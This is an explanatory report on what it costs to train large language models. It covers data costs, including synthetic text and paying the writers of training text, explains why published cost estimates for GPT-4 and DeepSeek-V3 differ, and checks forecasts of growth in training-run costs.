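Synthetic data is training text that a model writes. A developer might ask a strong model to rewrite messy web pages as clear explanations or write worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer then pays for GPU-hours instead of writers' wages.

Suppose the developer of the example run generates a fifth of its text, 1.2 trillion tokens, with an existing 30-billion-parameter model. At two FLOP per parameter per token, this synthetic text takes 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so at 5% utilisation it takes about 404,000 GPU-hours and costs $0.8 million. That adds more than half to the $1.5 million cost of the final run. Each million tokens costs about 67 cents to generate and 25 cents to train on.

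The price of synthetic training data depends mostly on the model that generates it. A model with 3 billion active parameters would need a tenth of the arithmetic of one with 30 billion, though its text might be worse. Quality control raises the price, since a developer that discards half of what it generates pays twice as much for each token it keeps.

The computing bill already includes the cost of synthetic text that a developer generates on its own cluster, but paying to generate it with another company's model is a separate expense. 虎嗅 reports that some Chinese suppliers mix machine-written text into their orders, so a developer that pays for human examples may unknowingly receive synthetic ones.

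### A data budget for the example run

The table combines these prices with invented quantities. The expert examples assume that a specialist earns $100 an hour and the supplier charges $150.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Free crawl | Close to zero |
| Filtering | A 1-billion-parameter model reads 60 trillion tokens | $0.2 million |
| Synthetic text | 1.2 trillion tokens at 5% utilisation | $0.8 million |
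| Expert examples | 10,000 hours at $150 | $1.5 million |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | 10,000 at 1,000–3,000 yuan | $1.5–4.4 million |
| Total | | $4.0–6.9 million |

Data on this scale would raise the $6.6 million development budget by 60% to 105%. A developer that used only free web text and public post-training examples could reduce its data cost to the cost of filtering. The $1.8 million already budgeted for experiments and failures may include some of the computing for filtering and synthetic text, so the estimator has to avoid counting it twice.

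### What would it cost to pay the writers?

All of these figures leave out pay for most of the people who wrote the training text. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the text from scratch. Economists call this a replacement cost, which is the price of making something again, regardless of what its owner paid for it.

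The method needs only the size of the dataset, a writing speed and a wage. Kandpal and Raffel assumed 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, which they regard as very conservative:

Cost = words ÷ 30 ÷ 60 × $3.85

That is about $2,139 per million words. The paper applies the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compares each result with the cost of training the model. Its abstract gives the cost of the text as 10 to 1,000 times the training cost, but its body gives a ratio of about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

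DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and put the cost of the final run at $5.576 million. If we count each token as one word, writing the text would take 8.2 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 4 million people. At $3.85 an hour, that work would cost $31.7 billion, about 5,700 times the cost of the run. Counting a token as three-quarters of a word lowers the total to $23.7 billion and the ratio to about 4,300.

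The next table repeats the calculation for two other models, again at one word per token. The computing cost for GPT-3 is Lambda's estimate, which assumes ideal conditions.

| | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Hours of writing | 167 million | 8.2 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Cost at $3.85 an hour | $0.64 billion | $31.7 billion | $12.8 billion |
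| Computing for the final run | $4.6 million | $5.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Ratio | 140 | 5,700 | 8,500 |

If a model trains on each text once, the size of the dataset doesn't affect the ratio of writing cost to computing cost, because twice as much text takes twice as long to write and twice as much computing. The ratio depends on how much computing each token needs and what that computing costs. It is higher for DeepSeek-V3 than for GPT-3 because V3 uses far fewer parameters per token and was trained on better chips. It will rise as computing gets cheaper, even if the cost of writing stays the same. It is lower for a model that trains on the same text several times, since people would have to write that text only once.

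### How well does the estimate hold up?

Nobody has paid these sums. Kandpal and Raffel describe the labour behind training data as an overlooked and "seldom paid" expense. They argue that paying the people who produced the data should be the largest cost of building a model, and they treat the unpaid sum as a financial liability for developers. Replacement cost suits this argument because it puts a value on the work, whereas a market price would often be zero, since developers can copy most web pages for free.

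The assumed wage and typing speed are both low. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, nearly twice the assumed wage, and the lawyers in PYMNTS' report earn about a hundred times as much. Typing thirty words a minute leaves no time for thought or research. At these rates a 90,000-word book takes 50 hours and costs $193. Anthropic is paying about 16 times that for each book in its settlement. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, to be split between author and publisher.

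Replacement cost overstates what developers would have had to offer for casual web text, because people had already written it for other reasons. Someone who posts a product review or answers a programming question doesn't expect a developer to pay for it. The writer may still deserve payment, since a novelist also writes for readers rather than for AI companies, and copyright law can still give the novelist a claim.

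A related problem is that many models learn from the same text. Charging the full cost of writing the web to each of 64 models counts some of the work up to 64 times. Correcting for this doesn't change the main result. If 64 developers split the $12.8 billion for the example run's text equally, each would pay $200 million, still more than 130 times the cost of the run.

Developers would also buy much less text if they had to pay this price. The example run's whole $6.6 million development budget would buy about 3.1 billion words, less than 0.1% of its dataset. No one could have trained a model like it at that price, so $12.8 billion can't be what buyers and writers would have agreed on. It measures the work that went into the text, not what the text is worth to a single developer.

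The claim in the paper's title is much weaker than its estimate. Writers' pay would exceed the example run's computing cost if the developer paid slightly more than $1.5 million for about 4.5 trillion words. That is about 33 cents per million words, or 3 cents per book. The argument that data should be the most expensive part of a model therefore doesn't depend on $3.85 an hour being the right wage, or on replacement cost being the right measure.

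At such low rates, distributing the money is harder than raising it. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement expects to spend about $15 million, or $31 per work, finding owners and processing claims, according to the court's order. A scheme that paid web writers individually would spend far more on administration than on payments to them. A collective fund, or payments only to the owners of large collections, would avoid most of that expense, but many individual writers would get nothing directly.

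### Why published training costs leave data out

Most published estimates of training cost leave out data. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's models covers only their final training runs, and Cottier and colleagues' broader estimate of development cost also excludes data.

Outsiders also struggle to estimate data costs, because no formula like the 6ND rule gives the price of a licence or an expert's time, and company accounts combine data with other expenses. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The remaining $8.59 billion covers salaries and other costs as well as any data in the research budget, so it is only an upper limit on that data spending.

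Leaving out the cost of data causes a small error for a model trained mostly on free web text, and a much larger one for a model trained on thousands of purchased tasks. Two models that used the same number of GPU-hours can therefore differ in cost by millions of dollars, and an estimate based only on computing won't include that difference.

Some data costs also arise after an estimate is published. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had already downloaded, the court approved the $1.5 billion settlement in 2026, and the remaining 30% of each payment was still due in late November, as Faisal reported. A cost estimate made when an early Claude model was released could not have included the settlement.

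## Why do estimates for the same model differ so widely?

Published figures for the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million. In arguments about DeepSeek-V3, people have quoted figures from $3 million to $1.6 billion. Most of the spread comes from differences in which costs are included, and some from differences in the prices assumed.

| Scope | Method | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
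|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Ownership cost | $40 million | – |
| Final run | Rental price | $78 million | $2.9 million or $5.576 million |
| All computing in development | Final run × 2.2 | $90 million | $12 million |
| Unclear | Remark by OpenAI's chief executive | "Much more" than $100 million | – |
| Development computing and staff | Component sum | $140–190 million | – |
| A year of company spending | Leaked figures | About $500 million (2022) | About $180 million (2025, infrastructure only) |
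| Buying the hardware | Chip counts and prices | $800 million (the run's cluster) | $1.6 billion (all of the company's servers) |

Comparing rental costs is roughly fair, and it puts GPT-4's final training run at 14 times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's. Comparing GPT-4's $800 million hardware bill with DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million rental cost gives a ratio of more than 140.

### GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues produced both the highest and the lowest figure for GPT-4, both for the same machines. The highest, $800 million, is the price of buying them, and the lowest, about $40 million, covers the value they lost during training plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues price an NVIDIA A100 chip at $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 with their factors for the server and the network, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 chips. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run took three months, the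 chips had already lost about 43% of their value when it began, which left $455 million. Three months used up about 8% of that, or $35 million, and electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

The same chips running for three months provide about 57 million GPU-hours. The 2024 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, used cloud rental prices and estimated about $78 million, or roughly $1.40 per GPU-hour. The ownership estimate works out to about 70 cents, so the twofold gap between the two comes from the price per GPU-hour.

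Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to Catenaa's *China's DeepSeek Said It Spend $294K On Training R1 Model* (2025). His wording leaves the scope open, so the remark need not contradict either estimate, and it fits the cost of the whole development well. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47–64% of development cost in the four models they studied, so the total with staff and energy would be about $140–190 million.

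A larger figure comes from OpenAI's budget. Leaked projections for 2022 listed $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other expenses. Counting all the computing, data and staff spending as the cost of GPT-4 gives about half a billion dollars. This is probably too high for one model, since OpenAI was also doing other research and serving customers that year.

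There is still a reasonable argument for counting this way. The low rental prices behind estimates like the $78 million apply only to customers who commit for years, so nobody can rent 26,000 chips for three months at those prices. On this view, a model costs whatever its developer must commit to spending to make it. But that money also pays for the computing behind later models, which would then look almost free.

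### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published its own figure for the final run in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used the rental-price method and assumed $2 per hour for each H800, the version of the H100 made for China.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

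DeepSeek wrote that the total covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. Some of that research went into DeepSeek-V2, where the company first tested the main features of V3's design. One of these features, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, took a team several months to develop, according to the SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

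The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Doing that in 2.664 million GPU-hours requires 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so the chips' maximum speed was higher than that peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also calls it implausible that DeepSeek misreported its training cost.

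*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. The hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's count, but the cost is only about half of DeepSeek's because the formulas imply a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. The close match in hours is partly luck, since the calculation gets its token count by applying the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to all 671 billion of V3's parameters.

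In September 2025 DeepSeek said that R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3, cost $294,000 to train on 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours. Catenaa reported 80 hours of training on the 512 chips, which comes to only 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000. Most of the rest went to R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained first.

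Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Including the base model, R1's final run cost about $5.9 million.

Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's hardware instead. They thought the company had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that all its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shares these machines with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and they use them for trading, research and serving users as well as training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated stock.

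Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure wrong and compared it to treating one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They are right that it leaves out research, staff and data. Their complaint that it also leaves out the cost of owning the hardware is weaker, because a rental price is supposed to cover that. The complaint would hold only if $2 an hour were too low for an H800 in late 2024, and that was close to the market price of an H100 at the time.

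Later reports help check the hardware estimate. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 talk to investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the company's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips. 虎嗅, which published the transcript, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that its numbers may contain errors because it came from speech recognition. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026).

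The 50,000 and 20,000 figures may not conflict much. If the remaining 30,000 chips in Patel and colleagues' count were mostly H20s, which have about 15% of the H100's speed for training arithmetic, the whole stock would equal about 24,500 H100s. A count of chips can differ by a factor of two from their computing power measured in H100s, even when both figures are right.

Spending reports have yet another scope. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) relays leaked figures that put DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure at about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. These sums include rented servers and purchased chips. The 2026 sum resembles Patel and colleagues' $1.6 billion only by coincidence, since their figure dates from January 2025 and covers hardware that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had acquired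 over several years.

### What people took $5.576 million to mean

In January 2025, after the release of R1, investors sold technology shares heavily. NVIDIA lost 17% of its value, about $600 billion, in one day (Sternlicht, 2025, *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*). Many people believed that a small Chinese company had built a rival to the best American models for under $6 million, and that American companies' huge chip orders might therefore be a mistake.

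DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covered only V3's final training run, priced at GPU rental rates. The company had not yet published any cost for R1, the model that caused the alarm. Commentators then compared the figure with American totals that covered much more. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2025, still compares $5–6 million for a version of V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

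A company can own 50,000 GPUs and still train one model on 2,048 of them for two months. Some sceptics also mistook the figure for DeepSeek's total spending, so when they heard that the company had tens of thousands of chips, they concluded that it must be lying.

Still, DeepSeek showed that a team with a good recipe could train a model comparable to GPT-4o in one run that would cost less than $6 million to rent. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another close competitor, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper rather than a hundred times cheaper.

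The cost of training DeepSeek-V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, which would be a factor of about 25 over the 28 months between the end of GPT-4's training and V3's release in December 2024. The rental cost fell by a factor of 14, and V3 was a better model. Part of that fall came from newer chips rather than better methods, so the comparison doesn't suggest a sudden break with earlier progress, though DeepSeek was unusually open about its methods.

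The figure was much weaker evidence of what it costs to enter the field. Even the multiplier of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues gives about $12 million for V3's development computing, and the multiples of 4.4 to 10.4 found in companies' research budgets give $25–58 million. DeepSeek also still needed chips, despite its cheap run. Its founder has since said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models" (quoted in Stan 2026, *China’s AI financing gap*).

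### MiniMax's $534,700

Five months after the DeepSeek panic, MiniMax released a reasoning model called M1 and said it had spent $534,700 renting the computing power to train it. The headline of Sternlicht's article described this as 200 times less than the cost of GPT-4, but the article itself compared it with GPT-4o, which probably cost more than $100 million to train, according to outside estimates.

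The $534,700 covers only the reinforcement learning stage of M1's training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists that stage as three weeks on 512 H800s, or 258,048 GPU-hours, at a cost of $0.53 million. It also lists 7.5 trillion tokens of further pretraining on top of an earlier MiniMax model, but gives no hours or cost for that pretraining.

The 6ND rule gives a rough cost for the missing pretraining. M1 has 46 billion active parameters, so training on 7.5 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 35% utilisation that DeepSeek reached on the same chip, this is 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $3.3 million at $2 an hour. Adding the published $534,700 brings the total to about $3.9 million, seven times the published figure. This total excludes the earlier model's original pretraining and any experiments. The published figure is also less than half a per cent of MiniMax's $141 million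 research compute bill for the year to September 2025.

M1's cost is harder for readers to judge than V3's because M1 was built on an earlier model, so it isn't obvious where to start counting. A company can truthfully quote the cost of the last stage alone, and the more stages it has already paid for, the cheaper its newest model appears.

### An error budget for the example run

Even people who agree on the scope will get different answers if they assume different utilisation rates or rental prices. The table shows the cost of the example run on H100s, in millions of dollars, for plausible values of each.

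| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,011,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 758,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 607,000 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The highest figure is 3.3 times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely, though, because both inputs would have to be wrong in the direction that raises the cost, or both in the direction that lowers it. For example, if there is a 5% chance that utilisation is below 30% and an independent 5% chance that the price is above $3, the chance of both is one in 400.

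Independent errors therefore partly cancel. Because the cost formula multiplies and divides its inputs, it is easiest to express each error as a factor above or below a middle value, and then combine the factors:

Combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

On a multiplicative scale, the middle of the utilisation range is about 39%, and each end differs from it by a factor of 1.29. The middle price is $2.12, and each end differs from it by a factor of 1.41. Combining the two factors through their natural logarithms gives 1.54, so the middle cost of $1.66 million has a likely range of about $1.1 million to $2.6 million.

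Suppose the developer hasn't published the model's size or the number of training tokens, and each could be half or twice the estimate. Adding these two errors raises the combined factor to 2.9, for a range of about $0.6 million to $4.8 million. Learning the exact price would lower the factor only to about 2.75, while learning the model's size would lower it to about 2.3. Reducing the largest error first is most useful because the small ones hardly change the combined factor.

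The formula only works for inputs that are independent and multiplied together, and real estimates often break both conditions. The ownership-cost method adds hardware and electricity costs together. Price and utilisation can also be linked, since new chips cost more per hour and often run at a lower share of their peak. If higher prices always came with lower utilisation, the errors would stop cancelling and the full range of $0.9–3.0 million would apply.

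Researchers estimate the range by simulation. They draw random values for the inputs thousands of times, calculate the cost each time, and report the middle 90% of the results. A simulation can add inputs as well as multiply them, use differently shaped distributions for different inputs, and draw linked inputs together. Cottier and colleagues used simulation for the ownership-cost method, with skewed, log-normal distributions for most inputs and symmetrical ones for utilisation and the yearly loss in hardware value.

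The simulation's results depended most on the number of chip-hours, known to within a factor of three, and the price of a GPU, known to within a factor of two. The formula above combines these two uncertainties into a factor of 3.7, close to the simulation's range of 0.3 to 4 times. This suggests that the other inputs add little uncertainty.

For GPT-4, that range runs from $12 million to $160 million around the $40 million estimate. The rental estimate of $78 million is well inside it, but the $500 million and $800 million figures are so far outside that errors in the inputs can't plausibly explain them. A simulation also can't show which costs an estimate leaves out, because it varies only the inputs that someone has chosen to include.

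### Which disagreements matter most

On the example run, the four sources of disagreement rank as follows.

| Source of disagreement | Ratio of highest to lowest | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 11 | Ownership cost of the final run ($1.19 million) and development including data ($13.5 million) |
| Price | 2 to 8 | $1.50 and $3 per GPU-hour, or the cheapest and dearest rental prices of 2026 |
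| Undisclosed model and data size | 7 | Each could be half or twice the estimate |
| Utilisation | 1.7 | 30% and 50% |

Differences in scope clearly matter most, and the ratio between estimates would be 34 if someone counted the purchase of the cluster. Price is second because it makes estimates differ even for models like DeepSeek-V3, whose developers publish everything else. Undisclosed size matters only for closed models, but for those it probably matters more than any reasonable disagreement about price.

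Utilisation is the smallest source of disagreement between estimates for an ordinary pretraining run on H100s. It would matter more for newer chips and for reinforcement learning, where developers have measured much lower utilisation.

### What a published figure should state

Most of these disagreements would disappear if developers and estimators gave a few more details. A useful cost figure should state:

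- which stages it covers, and whether it includes the training of any earlier model that this one builds on
- the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip, and whether idle and repeated hours count
- the price per GPU-hour, its date, and whether anyone paid it
- the number of active parameters and training tokens, so that others can check the hours
- what it leaves out, such as experiments, staff and data
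- a range, if any input is a guess.

GPU-hours are more useful than a dollar figure because readers can apply their own price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 6 million H200-hours for Apertus-70B, an open model, but gives no cost. Those hours would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour and $18 million at $3.

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a paper about a project in which AI agents did much of the work, includes a good, short cost statement. The total is $7,703, of which $4,040 is for 2,020 GPU-hours at $2 each and most of the rest is for the language models behind the agents, at list prices. The paper identifies the $2 rate as an assumption and explains how the researchers measured each part. It also notes that some early training jobs had no central log, and that an allowance for them would raise the GPU-hours by about 6%.

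DeepSeek gave nearly everything on the list for V3, and readers still misunderstood it. The layout may have contributed. The caption of the cost table mentions the assumed price of $2, but the sentence that excludes research and experiments is in the main text, so anyone who copied only the table left that sentence out.

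## Have the costs of the largest runs grown as forecast?

Cost estimates for a single model can be far off, but the growth rate can still be right if every estimate was made the same way. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training runs of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. That is now a few weeks away, so the forecast can be checked against what is known about recent models.

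### Fitting the trend

Cottier and colleagues started from Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. For the main trend, they used the 41 of these that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released.

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's cost against its publication date. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which means that cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and doubled about every nine months. Publication date explains 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so individual models often lie well above or below the line. The interval of 2.0 to 2.9 describes uncertainty about the growth rate, and the range for any single model's cost is much wider.

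The growth rate hardly changed when the researchers selected the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, or when they assumed hardware lost value at a different rate. Costs estimated from rental prices grew 2.5 times a year. About half of the models used Google's own chips, and excluding those models raised the rate to 2.9 or 3.0 times a year (the paper gives both).

This change is probably due to how the researchers priced Google's chips. They estimated slightly over $5,000 for every generation of the TPU, while the price of NVIDIA's leading chip rose from $5,699 in 2016 to $15,000 in 2020. Google's later runs therefore look cheap compared with those of its rivals, which flattens the trend line. Some of Google's game-playing systems were also very expensive for their time, which raises the early end of the line and flattens it further. The growth rate without TPUs is based on real prices,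 but it leaves out one of the largest developers.

### How the choice of models changes the rate

Ben Cottier had already estimated the growth rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). Across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, the cost of the final run grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). For 25 "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, it grew only about 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). Cottier thought the large-scale rate was low mainly because the sample began with extreme cases, such as Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which made later models look less exceptional.

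The last column below applies each rate to the ownership-cost estimate of $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | Cost at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, large-scale systems | 25 | 1.6 times | $0.2 billion |
| 2024, top ten at release | 41 | 2.4 times | $1.1 billion |
| 2024, top ten, rental prices | 36 | 2.5 times | $1.3 billion |
| 2024, top ten without TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times | $2.6 billion |
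| 2023, all systems | 124 | 3.1 times | $2.9 billion |
| November 2026, Epoch AI's current rate | Not stated | 3.5 times | $4.7 billion |

The current rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, and is close to what the dashboard's other figures imply. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives an implied growth in cost of about 3.4 times a year.

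Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in cost over several years. Epoch AI's median forecast, published by Fortune (2024), was that the hardware for the most expensive run would cost $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the forecast "a naive extrapolation". Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million would give about $15 billion at the start of 2030 and $37 billion at the end.

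### The billion-dollar forecast in late 2026

No public estimate of a final run has reached $1 billion. An Epoch AI page lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The page may be out of date, because the data centre it names as the largest has less than half the capacity of the one on the November dashboard. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, follows the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

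Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or $1.99 per hour, which looks like a rental price. Malik's *70 Years of AI* gives $388 million as the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database up to 2025. If that figure is also for Grok 4, it comes to $1.58 per hour, almost the same as the ownership cost calculated earlier for the example run.

The forecast used ownership costs, so Grok 4's $388 million is the fairer figure to compare with it. Costs growing 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 would have reached about $310 million in July 2025, so Grok 4 was slightly ahead of the trend. By July 2026 the same trend had reached about $740 million, and the highest known cost was about half that. A publicly announced model would now have to cost two and a half times as much as Grok 4 to meet the forecast on time.

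The forecast in Cottier's 2023 report has held up surprisingly well. After adjusting for biases in the data, Cottier guessed that the most expensive run in 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Cottier assumed slow growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year after that, which gives about $950 million in 2027. The close match for 2025 is partly luck, given the width of the range. Extrapolating the unadjusted large-scale trend gave a much worse forecast of only $80 million by 2030.

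### How firm the recent estimates are

The models with the highest estimated costs are also the ones whose developers disclosed the least.

| Model | Estimated cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | About $390 million | Assumed number of chips and length of run, partly from satellite images |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | $390–490 million | What is known about Grok 3, scaled up by assumption |
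| Beam, 2026 | About $45 million | Reflection AI's own account of about 10 million GPU-hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 2026 | About $13 million | Xiaomi's token count and published reinforcement learning cost |

For Beam, this prices each chip in proportion to its peak speed, using $2 for an H100 as the baseline. Both of the firmer estimates are for models that cost less than an eighth as much as Grok 4.

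The Grok 4 figures also don't fit together well. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have had to average 57% of their peak speed, while Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3.1 on the same type of chip. At 35% utilisation, the run would take about 400 million H100-hours and cost $800 million at $2 per hour. Either the hours are too low or the FLOP count is too high, but the published estimates aren't enough to tell which.

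Larger runs may also have taken place without any public estimate. A billion-dollar run at Grok 4's price per hour would need about 500 million H100-hours. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, so it could supply those hours in two weeks.

Money is no longer an obstacle either. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter by September. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. In 2024 about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and training, and 9.6% of that portion went to final runs. At the same shares, $50 billion would include $3.6 billion for final runs. Even if research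 and training took only 40%, and final runs 5% of that, final runs would get $1 billion, though OpenAI might divide it among several models.

It therefore seems more likely than not that some developer has spent $1 billion on a final run, or soon will. The main reason for doubt is that developers have found other uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute for experiments that compare training recipes. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A developer that saw this result might reasonably have spent its next $1 billion on finding better recipes.

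### Amodei's predictions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise much faster. In August 2023 he predicted models costing $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025, according to Fortune. In April 2024 he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years.

Public estimates don't support either prediction. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 mostly in 2024, for less than $500 million. A $10 billion run would cost more than 20 times as much as Grok 4. Anthropic itself can't have spent that much on a run in 2025, because it spent $7.33 billion on all its compute and infrastructure that year.

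But Amodei may have meant the price of buying the hardware. Cottier and colleagues took his 2024 remark to refer to the cost charged to a run, and they found that the hardware price for the largest runs was growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $800 million would grow to about $10 billion by the end of 2025, which is close to his prediction.

### The falling cost of the same ability

The record training cost has risen, but the cost of matching an existing model has fallen quickly. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are a useful comparison because both have cost estimates based on rental prices and V3 was the better model. The GPU-hour estimate for GPT-4 assumes a three-month run on about 26,000 A100s.

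| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Training finished August 2022 | Released December 2024 | 28 months |
| GPU-hours | 57 million (A100) | 2.8 million (H800) | 20 times |
| The same hours at the H800's speed | 18 million | 2.8 million | 6.4 times |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.40 | $2.00 | – |
| Peak arithmetic per dollar | 0.8 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.2 times |
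| Rental cost | $78 million | $5.6 million | 14 times |

An H800 costs more per hour than an A100 but has about three times the peak speed, so better hardware made the run 2.2 times cheaper. The remaining factor of 6.4 came from everything else that reduced chip time, including improvements to the training software, the text and the model's design. Overall, the cost fell about threefold a year.

DBRX gives some idea of how much of this comes from the training text. Its recipe needed 3.7 times fewer FLOP than MPT-7B's to reach the same score. Databricks credited the new text with at least a factor of two, so the other changes contributed at most a factor of about 1.9. This is one company's comparison on its own tests, but it suggests that choosing better text mattered at least as much as improving the model's design and training method.

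Hardware doesn't lower training costs steadily. H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, so repeating an old run on rented H100s would have cost more than a year earlier. Between GPT-4 and V3, better recipes cut the hours needed by an average factor of 2.2 a year. If they had done the same in the year to November 2026, the run would still have cost about 30% less.

The cost of using models has fallen faster than the cost of training them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This rate doesn't apply to training budgets, because developers who overtrain small models spend more on training to make each answer cheaper.

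### Why both trends hold at once

Cheaper compute lowers the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability. It lowers the cost of the largest run only if developers keep their runs the same size, and they have instead increased the compute they use fivefold a year while its price fell by about a third.

A developer that wants GPT-4's level of ability can now keep the savings, but one competing to have the best model has to spend them on more training, because its rivals can use the same chips and many of the same techniques. At V3's price, GPT-4's $78 million would pay for 14 times as much training as V3 had. Increases this large are necessary because, under scaling laws, each doubling of a model's size improves its predictions only slightly.

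Revenue has made the larger runs affordable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. If investors or customers stopped paying for better models, the largest runs could stop growing even while the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability continued to fall.

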